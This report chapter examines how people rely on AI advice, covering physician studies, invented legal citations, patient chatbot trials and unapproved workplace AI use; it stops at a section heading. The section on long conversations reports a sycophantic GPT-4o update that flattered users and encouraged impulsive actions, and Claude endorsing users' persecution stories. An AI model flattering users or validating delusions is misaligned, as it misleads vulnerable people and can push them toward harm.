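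*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) measured both rates in 46 physicians from 21 countries who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer given by CORA, a system that searches medical texts before a language model responds, along with the passages it cited. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they kept or changed their own. This produced 736 pairs of answers.

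Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, so the physicians took good advice about two times in three and resisted bad advice about as often. Blind trust would have produced an RSR near zero. The published counts imply the following breakdown:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 473 decisions, 467 right at the end | 48 decisions, 31 right at the end |
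| **Physician wrong at first** | 171 decisions, 110 right at the end | 44 decisions, none right at the end |

The physicians corrected 110 errors and introduced 23. In 17 of the new errors, the physician followed wrong advice from CORA, and in the other six the physician dropped a right answer that matched CORA's. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again. That probably helped little, however, since no physician found the right answer on the 44 questions where both their first answer and CORA's were wrong, though those questions may also have been the hardest.

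Physicians were more likely to follow CORA when they thought its citations supported its answer, whether or not that answer was right. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians switched to its answer (RAIR) in 77% of cases if they thought at least one cited passage supported it, but in only 34% if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician was right, physicians kept their own answer (RSR) in only 35% of cases if they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer, compared with 92% if they thought none did.

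The physicians had good reason to give weight to the citations. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought the citations supported the answer, and on 66% of those where they did not. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

The 35% figure comes from 23 decisions, and the margin of error puts it anywhere from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have rated them more generously. The experiment is therefore better evidence that physicians rely on citations than of how much a misleading citation changes their minds.

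### Harm inside a net benefit

RAIR and RSR can be used to work out when imperfect reliance helps on balance. Take, purely as an illustration, a person who is right 70% of the time alone and has the same two rates as the physicians. Assume that the AI's errors are independent of the person's, and call the AI's accuracy *a*. Then:

- share of cases that improve = 0.30 × *a* × 0.643
- share of cases that get worse = 0.70 × (1 − *a*) × 0.354

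The last figure, 0.354, is the chance of giving in to wrong advice, or 1 minus the RSR. The two shares are equal when *a* is about 0.56, so the person gains overall if the AI is right more often than that. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, about 17% of cases improve and 2.5% get worse, which raises the person's accuracy from 70% to about 85%.

Over-reliance can thus harm some patients even when the tool helps many more. Among 10,000 patients, about 1,740 would get a right answer instead of a wrong one, and about 250 would get a wrong answer instead of a right one. A better way of working might prevent many of those 250 errors, but withdrawing the tool would be a mistake unless the new errors were, on average, at least about seven times as harmful as the ones it corrected. That could happen if the tool mostly corrected the names of harmless rashes and occasionally led a doctor to abandon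 a correct cancer diagnosis.

In practice, an AI's errors are rarely independent of its user's. CORA was wrong on 9% of the questions that physicians had answered correctly and 20% of those they had answered incorrectly, presumably because some questions are hard for everyone. This overlap makes both effects smaller, because the AI has fewer chances to mislead a user who knows the answer or correct one who doesn't. It also means that the AI is wrong more often on questions where its user is less able to notice the error.

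### When a check is worth making

Checking takes time, so nobody can sensibly check everything. For the person doing it, a check pays when:

cost of the check < error rate × chance of catching the error × loss the checker bears

Suppose 4% of a tool's outputs are wrong, a check catches 75% of errors, and each uncaught error costs the checker £100. Checking an output then saves an average of 0.04 × 0.75 × £100 = £3, so it is worthwhile if it takes £2 worth of time.

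Now suppose a new version of the tool is wrong only 1% of the time. The same check is then worth 75p, so a sensible person stops making it. Before the upgrade, the check missed a quarter of the errors, so 1% of outputs were both wrong and accepted. After the upgrade, the tool makes a quarter as many errors, but nobody checks for them, so 1% of outputs are still both wrong and accepted.

People who check less as a system improves may be making a good decision, at least when they bear the losses themselves. For example, someone who used to lose £3 per output, £2 in checking and £1 in errors, and now loses only £1 in total is better off.

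Skipping the check is a bad decision when someone else bears the loss. Suppose the outputs are medical summaries, and an error costs a patient £10,000 but costs the clerk who missed it only £100. With the improved tool, each check would take £2 worth of the clerk's time and spare patients an average of £75 in harm. But the check is worth only 75p to the clerk, so the clerk skips it, and patients lose an average of £100 per summary. Most clerks presumably care about patients, which raises the loss they feel, but a manager who counts summaries per hour also raises the cost of each check.

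People also have to guess how often a tool is wrong. Someone who reads 100 outputs from a tool with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of seeing no errors, and someone who has stopped checking will miss more of the errors that do occur. People can also get worse at catching errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. If a person's skill fades, each check becomes less useful, which gives them another reason to skip it.

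Beck and colleagues tested some of these factors in an experiment. Half of their participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a statement as wrong, so objecting took more work than agreeing. These participants objected less often, so they accepted more wrong statements, as the formula would suggest, but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other half, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Bengio and colleagues correctly cite the experiment as evidence that extra effort makes people less likely to correct an AI, but the effort did not make participants less accurate overall.

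Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a bonus of 75p if they finished in the most accurate 10%, and it made no difference. The researchers suggest that the bonus, worth an average of 7.5p per person, may have been too small. They also suggest that people may already have been trying as hard as they could, in which case no bonus would have helped them with rules they did not understand.

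The experiment also tested whether first impressions matter. Some participants saw three correct statements at the start and others saw three wrong ones, but the two groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. Bengio and colleagues cite other research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour, so the effect of first impressions probably depends on the task.

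Attitudes to AI made more difference than pay or first impressions. Participants who had been more sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct statements. Fewer than half of the participants had taken that survey, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways. Every participant saw statements that supposedly came from an AI, so the experiment can't show how many errors they would have made without any suggestion.

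### Wrong advice given to experts

Experts resist wrong advice better than novices do, but they are far from immune to it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

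The AI improved their estimates overall, but it also led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range found in earlier medical studies. Such rates depend heavily on the denominator. For example, the 17 cases in which CORA led a physician to abandon a right answer are 35% of the cases where that could have happened, but only 2% of all decisions.

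Estimates on a scale allow a finer measure than right or wrong, called the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice they receive. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues report that people generally move about 30% of the way towards advice, and that family doctors in one study of cancer risk moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own, according to a statistical model.

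Moving halfway toward advice can be reasonable, because the average of two independent, equally good estimates is usually better than either. It becomes a problem when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice, and we can't tell from weight of advice alone whether they do.

Time pressure made the pathology experts rely more on the AI. They did not abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did, their new estimates were further from the truth. The AI also reduced the harm that the time limit did to their overall performance, so a hurried expert was still better off with it. Of the other studies that Rosbach and colleagues cite, some found that people in a hurry rely on automation more, and others found that they rely on it less.

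*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that tested what happens when doctors receive deliberately wrong advice. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

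The physicians who could see the flawed recommendations scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with error-free recommendations scored 85%. The adjusted gap was 14 percentage points. Training did not make the physicians immune to errors in the recommendations, which fits the older finding by Parasuraman and Manzey. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

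The comparison group had correct advice on every case, which presumably raised its scores and accounts for part of the 14-point gap. The gap therefore does not show that ChatGPT made anyone perform worse than they would have without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* does report such a loss, in a simulation where wrong AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than when they worked alone.

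Some of the largest effects come from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Few clinics would keep using a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment is a better guide to how strongly people can defer than to how often they make mistakes in practice.

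The physicians who used CORA resisted wrong advice more often than that, possibly because they had to commit to their own answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds. Designers can change the order in some tools, but a document summariser has to show its output first because its purpose is to save people from reading the original. An RSR of 65% may therefore be too optimistic for summarisers.

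### When people trust too little

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and studies that did find bias among experts on realistic tasks found a much weaker one. People may accept wrong advice in experiments partly because they have no reason to care. If so, some laboratory figures are too high for professionals. Experts judging written cases still make many of these errors, as the physicians with CORA did, but no real patient depends on their answers either.

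Other experiments find that people benefit surprisingly little from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with access to a language model and some with only conventional resources. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it.

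Later results are somewhat more favourable to doctors who work with AI. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. Reviews that combine many experiments find that doctors with language models do better on average than doctors alone, but results vary widely and positive studies may be more likely to be published. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that the benefits may be larger for doctors trained in AI. Training could help people use good advice even if, as in Pakistan, it does not protect them from bad advice.

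Some researchers think that human checking will soon do more harm than good. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA by bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They cite a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments in which adding an AI improved results when people were better at the task, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better. They attribute this partly to *algorithm aversion*, a tendency, strongest in highly trained experts, to override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. They concede that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. One co-author runs an AI healthcare company, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI.

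The figures for CORA support part of their argument. CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who had its help. The physicians left 61 errors uncorrected because they did not take correct advice, and made 17 new ones because they took wrong advice. Too little trust therefore caused more than three times as many errors as too much. If the physicians had followed CORA every time, total errors would have fallen from 128 to 92, but they would have caught none of CORA's mistakes. Whether that would be better for real patients would depend on how serious the remaining errors were.

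Someone compiling an incident archive could record the 17 new errors but would have no reason to record the 61 uncorrected ones. If a doctor ignores a correct suggestion and sticks with a wrong diagnosis, the patient would have suffered the same harm without the AI, so the case fails the but-for test. Archives can therefore show the harm from over-trust but almost none of the harm from users trusting AI too little.

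## People who act on chatbot answers in court, in illness and in distress

People who take a chatbot's answer to court, or use it to decide whether a headache can wait, have much more at stake than the doctors in those experiments, who were not treating real patients. Court records are the best evidence of what happens when people act on these answers, because judges describe the mistakes in writing. The evidence about patients and people in distress is more limited, but it suggests that conversations with chatbots can also go wrong in ways other than users trusting them too much.

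### How an invented case reaches a judge

Lawyers in the United States and many other countries support their arguments by citing earlier decisions by name, court and reference number. A language model can produce a convincing citation for a decision that was never made, an error called a *hallucination*. Someone copies the citation into a brief, which a lawyer signs and files without looking up the case. The opposing lawyer or the judge's staff then search for the decision and find nothing.

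*Mata v. Avianca* was the first such case to become widely known. In June 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, penalised two lawyers whose brief relied on decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that appeals courts now quote that line to other lawyers.

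Castel attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion, with a watermark warning against citing it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal research services, at first took in the decision's full text and added links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days. Until then, a lawyer checking whether the decision was real could presumably have found it there.

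Looking up whether a case exists is one of the cheapest ways to check an AI answer. Hicks describes a free tool on CourtListener, a public archive of court decisions, that leads from a citation to the case. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports that fines for invented citations in the United States most often fall between $1,000 and $5,000. Suppose one citation in a hundred is false, the court notices and imposes a $2,000 fine, and each lookup takes a minute. Looking up a citation then saves an average of $20 in fines and costs $5 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Lawyers who skip the check therefore probably do so because they don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, or because they assume that someone else has looked, rather than because they have judged it too expensive.

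Other errors take longer to find, because the lookup tool can confirm that a case exists but someone still has to read it. A brief can attribute a false quotation to a real case, cite a real case for something it did not decide, or rely on a decision that a higher court has overturned.

### Counting the court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a public database of these cases. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. With a few exceptions, it leaves out mere allegations, and it is not meant to cover every fake citation. By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About two-thirds come from the United States. In October, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed were American, according to the software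 vendor Vaquill AI (2026).

Langham reports 11 American cases for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for the first seven months of 2026. UNC Law Library reported that when the American total was 1,058 in June 2026, about 60% of the cases involved people without a lawyer and 40% involved lawyers. Judges and expert witnesses account for a handful more.

The 60% is striking because most litigants have lawyers. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people without lawyers brought 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in the 2025 financial year, up from a long-run average of 11%. If that share held for all American courts, a case with a self-represented party would be roughly seven times as likely to end up in the database as one without. The comparison is crude, since a third of the American entries come from state courts, and lawyers may check a self-represented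 opponent's citations with particular care. But the gap is too large for those problems to explain easily. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gives two likely reasons. People without lawyers have no access to commercial legal databases, and they often do not know that AI can make up a case.

Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

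The fall may be smaller than it looks, because cases reach the database late. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave a total of 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years, so Charlotin had added about 230 older cases since December. If the third quarter of 2026 gains late cases at a similar rate, most or all of its 19% drop from the first quarter could disappear.

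Some evidence also goes against his explanation. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But the test does not cover the models people were using in late 2026, and a chatbot that searches a legal archive before answering may do much better than the same model working from memory.

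If many more people are using AI to write court documents, even a flat count would suggest that the error rate is falling. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a Stanford study of civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, which found signs of AI writing in more than a third of those that didn't involve debt collection. But fewer invented cases would not necessarily mean fewer harmful briefs. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Such a brief cites real cases, so an opponent would have little reason to complain and Charlotin would have nothing to record.

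### The lawyers and their explanations

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used the database to find out which lawyers get caught. Her 114 American cases, from June 2023 to early October 2025, involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's lawyer was at fault in 56% of the cases, and the defendant's in 31%.

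Her figures are a better guide to who appears in the database than to who is careless. She does not compare them with small firms' share of court work, and these firms represent many of the individuals who sue companies. A large firm may also have staff who check citations before a brief is filed, so its lawyers could trust chatbots just as much and rarely get caught. Still, a lawyer working alone has nobody else to notice a mistake.

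Only 34 of the cases named the AI tool. Eighteen of those involved ChatGPT, but six involved tools from Westlaw and three involved tools from Lexis, which lawyers buy for legal research. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 test in which AI research tools that draw on a legal database hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Lawyers who avoid ChatGPT because it makes things up can therefore have the same problem with a professional product. A Louisiana lawyer told a court that she had mistakenly verified her citations with an AI-assisted Westlaw tool.

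Her account comes from 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, which collected lawyers' explanations to courts. They most often blamed an assistant. A lawyer in Indiana had three days to file a brief, asked a paralegal to draft it and did not have time to review it carefully. A lawyer in Florida, who was working for free and had little experience of appeals, hired a freelance paralegal and filed the result without checking the cases. Others mentioned illness, a spouse's death or a failed internet connection. A California lawyer fined $10,000 said he had not known that generative AI often invents sources.

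These people were trying to avoid punishment, so they had reason to make their mistakes sound innocent. Some of their explanations are hard to believe, such as a New York lawyer's suggestion that malware might have altered his citations. But the stories about assistants describe a plausible way for an error to go unnoticed. The assistant trusts the chatbot, the lawyer trusts the assistant, and each may assume the other has checked the work. The lawyer who signs the filing may never have used AI, so the court may punish someone other than the person who over-relied on the chatbot.

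### Why courts expose errors that offices hide

When a court filing cites an invented case, the opposing lawyer knows how to look it up and gains by showing that it does not exist. The judge's staff also read the citations, because the judge may have to rely on them. Public records show whether a case exists, so there is little room for argument. If the judge then writes a decision about the error, researchers can find it. As of early June 2026, Lexis had put warnings about suspect citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, fairly close to Charlotin's American total.

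AI errors are more likely to be caught and made public in court than in almost any other workplace. No one pays an opponent to search a hospital's AI summaries for mistakes, and a manager who relies on a false sales figure does not have to publish an account of it. The number of court cases is therefore poor evidence that lawyers are more careless with AI than doctors or accountants. Even in court, some errors must go unnoticed. UNC Law Library calls it "somewhat chilling" that the known cases are only those in which someone got caught and the court reported it. A dispute that settles early may produce no decision that mentions the error, and two opponents without lawyers may both fail to check.

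Judges also sometimes decide what the person intended, a detail that incident archives hardly ever record. In *Gharavi v. Google* (January 2026), a lawyer cited a criminal case that did not exist. According to Charlotin's entry, the court traced the error to the research service Bloomberg Law and refused to impose sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith.

Other litigants look much less innocent. In *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026), Charlotin says that many sanctioned self-represented litigants are also vexatious litigants, who use lawsuits to harass or wear down an opponent. One man sued two internet companies over single-character website names such as "a.com". He repeatedly filed fake citations, even after apologising for earlier ones, and said he was training five other people to use AI to sue the same companies.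 The judge called the litigation "bad faith" and ordered him to pay more than $66,000 towards the other side's legal fees. His 456-page appeal brief included at least two motions in which the judge had already pointed out invented cases.

Someone who has never heard of hallucinations and files an invented citation has made an honest mistake. If the judge warns them and they file another without checking it, they are being reckless, though they may still believe in their case and so remain a good-faith user in the broad sense. Someone who files papers to exhaust an opponent intends harm, whether or not they know that a particular citation is false. The 60% share for people without lawyers includes all three kinds of filer, and no published count separates them.

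Some evidence suggests that serial litigants are not typical of people who use AI to sue. *The New Pro Se* (2026) looked at complaints that people without lawyers filed in two groups of federal cases, civil rights and "other statutory" claims. It estimated from writing style that AI had helped with 13.9% of the complaints that did not use a standard form. The AI-assisted complaints came disproportionately from people with no earlier lawsuit on record. Courts were also more likely to dismiss them, so the AI evidently did not make weak claims succeed. But the study did not measure invented citations, and vexatious litigants could still be responsible for a large share of those.

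### Patients who leave out the important detail

Far more people ask chatbots about their health than about lawsuits. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well chatbots help people make medical decisions in a randomised trial, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and 1,298 people in Britain had to work out what was wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language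 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine, the NHS website or their own experience.

| | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| **Models given the scenarios directly** | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| **People using the models** | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group at identifying the condition or choosing a course of action. The models alone identified the condition 94.9% of the time, but people using them did so about 60 percentage points less often. The gap was only about 12 points for the course of action, mainly because the models were not very good at choosing one to begin with. An ill person may care more about whether to call an ambulance than about the name of the disease, so the 94.9% figure makes the models look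 more useful than they were.

In the roughly 30 conversations the researchers read closely, people often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Two people described the same bleed on the brain. One mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told them to go to hospital. The other wrote of a "terrible" headache, and the model advised lying down in a dark room. A neurologist would have asked how quickly the pain began and how it compared with earlier headaches, but the patient could not be expected to know that the choice of adjective mattered.

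The model often mixed its good advice with bad, and the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that users struggled to tell the two apart. Someone who ignores a correct diagnosis given alongside bad advice is trusting the model too little, the opposite of automation bias. Telling patients to be more sceptical could therefore make this problem worse.

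In a hypothetical example, getting missing facts from patients helps more than making the model's diagnoses more accurate. Suppose 60% of patients mention every important fact, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and 65% of the patients given the right answer pick it out of the reply and accept it. If patients who leave something out never get the right answer, about 37% of all patients end up with it. A model that always named the right condition when given all the facts would raise that only to 39%. If instead the model asked follow-up questions, so that 90% of patients supplied every important fact, the share would rise to 56%.

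Doctors have long identified the relevant symptoms by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis a doctor made after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. In a medical exam question, someone has already picked out the relevant symptoms and put them in clinical language. High scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence of how well a model copes with a frightened person who does not know what to mention.

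Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the study's medical work, warned that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. The trial supports a weaker conclusion, that chatbots gave the average user no benefit over their usual methods. It does not show that chatbots made decisions worse. A patient with a bleed on the brain who lies down in a dark room after asking a chatbot might have done the same after a web search. The participants were also healthy people acting out a written scenario. Someone with a real headache can feel symptoms that the scenario left out, though pain and fear could also make them worse at describing it.

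All three models were already old by the time the trial appeared. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluated a newer product, the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's race or sex to produce 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. It advised patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to get checked within 24 to 48 hours, when they needed to go to an emergency department. If a friend or relative in the case played down the symptoms, borderline recommendations were much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care.

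*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated part of the test with newer models and argues that the failures were partly due to the format of the questions. Neither test had live users. The tests help assess whether the model gives good advice when it has the facts, but they cannot show whether patients now supply those facts more reliably or understand the advice better than they did in the Oxford trial.

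### Long conversations that confirm a false belief

Some people talk to a chatbot for hours about a worry, a grievance or a theory. Such a conversation can do harm even if no single reply is badly wrong. Suppose someone writes that their neighbours seem to be watching them. The reply treats this as a reasonable concern and suggests what the neighbours might want. The person writes back with more certainty. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, which soon includes several pages that treat the surveillance as real. A friend would probably have objected at some point.

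Training can make a model more likely to go along with a user's delusion. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The users who pressed thumbs-up presumably liked the reply and didn't know they were helping to train a model that would agree with someone else's delusion.

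*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about relationships or lifestyle. In some severe cases, Claude endorsed stories of persecution or users' grandiose ideas about who they were. Users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations more favourably than others, so a company that relies on ratings could miss the problem or make it worse.

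*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users (700 per million) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% (1,500 per million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused these signs. People with psychosis also use chatbots, so some of these conversations would occur even if the chatbot always responded perfectly.

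The best experiment on dependence, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has a similar gap. It followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But the researchers randomly assigned only the form of the chatbot (text or one of two voices) and the kind of conversation. Participants chose how long to talk, so the experiment doesn't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used the chatbot more. It also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

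It is well established that chatbots sometimes agree with delusional beliefs and that some users become attached to chatbots. No one knows how often a chatbot makes a healthy person delusional or worsens an existing illness. Researchers could not ethically assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that feeds their delusions, but they could record the mental health of large numbers of people before they start using chatbots and then follow them over time. This would at least show whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first.

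Safeguards for people in crisis do not always work when they are most needed. In the test of ChatGPT Health, messages directing suicidal patients to help appeared unpredictably, and less often when the patient described a specific method, which is usually a sign of greater danger. It is hard to blame the user for such failures, since a person in a psychotic or suicidal crisis may be unable to check a chatbot's answers.

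### Who bears the harm

Patients who wait too long to see a doctor and self-represented litigants who cite fake cases mostly harm themselves. According to Strom, courts in the United States had fined at least 24 such litigants or ordered them to pay costs by March 2026. But a lawyer's mistake can harm a client who had no say in how the lawyer did the research. Pfefferkorn notes that the affected filings include criminal cases and cases about whether parents keep their children.

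Their opponents also pay. Kristin White, a Denver lawyer who defends employers, told Strom that employment claims from people without lawyers cost 10% to 15% more to defend against than typical ones. She suspects that most of these people use AI, but she has not compared them with those who don't, so part of the extra cost may come from having no lawyer. In the case about website names, the companies' lawyers asked for more than $210,000 for time spent on fake citations and other bad-faith filings, and the award was about $66,000.

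Delusions can also lead people to hurt others. In December 2025 the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's paranoid beliefs before he killed her. The allegation does not establish that he would have acted differently without the chatbot, which would be hard to prove in any single case.

The same reliance can harm both the user and a third party. In March 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement with her employer. If that is true, she lost professional help she probably needed, and the insurer had to pay to fight a dispute it thought was over.

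## Employees who use AI tools their employer has not approved

The people harmed by an employee's reliance on a chatbot may not know that anyone is using one. Surveys and network data both indicate that this unapproved use, known as shadow AI, is very common. It is much harder to find out how often it leads to a loss. The most widely quoted figures come from a study in which companies report whether an incident "involved" shadow AI, not whether shadow AI caused it.

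### From a pressing task to an outside tool

A hypothetical analyst at an insurance company has to summarise 40 customer complaints by five o'clock. The company's approved assistant cannot open the files, and approval for another one takes six weeks. A free chatbot is available immediately, so the analyst pastes in the complaints, gets a decent summary within a minute and sends it to a manager. Nothing seems to go wrong, so the analyst does it again the next week, and a month later connects the chatbot to a work mailbox to avoid pasting.

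Most shadow AI use is probably mundane. According to *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on risks to critical infrastructure, employees mainly use unapproved AI to draft and summarise documents, write and review code, analyse data, prepare presentations and communicate with customers. Some also use it to support operational decisions. They often use consumer products and personal accounts, but sometimes the AI is a feature in software the employer already uses, and an employee may not realise that it needs approval.

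The analyst has given customers' personal data to an outside company by pasting in the complaints. The insurer has no contract with that company covering the analyst's personal account, so it may be unable to make the company delete the data. If the analyst changes jobs, the conversations will still be in that account. The disclosure may also break privacy law, even if nobody misuses the data.

In the best-known case, Samsung discovered in 2023 that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, and it then banned generative AI tools for its staff, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that source code was still the most common type of data that employees sent to outside AI models in 2025.

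Using unapproved tools can also put legal privilege at risk. Privilege lets a client keep communications with a lawyer out of court, but generally only if the client keeps them confidential. If a manager pastes a lawyer's letter into a consumer chatbot to simplify it, an opponent could argue that the company has given up the privilege. The argument might fail, depending on the country and the chatbot's terms of service, but the company would still have to pay to contest it.

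Companies also lose track of how they made decisions. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*, an analysis of IBM's annual data breach study, explains that prompts and AI outputs can be business records or evidence in a lawsuit. A company that expects to be sued normally issues a legal hold, an instruction to preserve relevant material, but a hold "cannot reach a system nobody knows exists". If a customer sued over a rejected complaint, the insurer might be unable to show what the analyst had asked the chatbot or what it had left out.

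The manager who receives the summary thinks a person wrote it, and so has no reason to look for the mistakes that AI makes. The lawyers who blamed their assistants for invented cases described much the same problem. The problem may be worst in the work that most needs checking. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks.

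### Why well-meaning staff break rules

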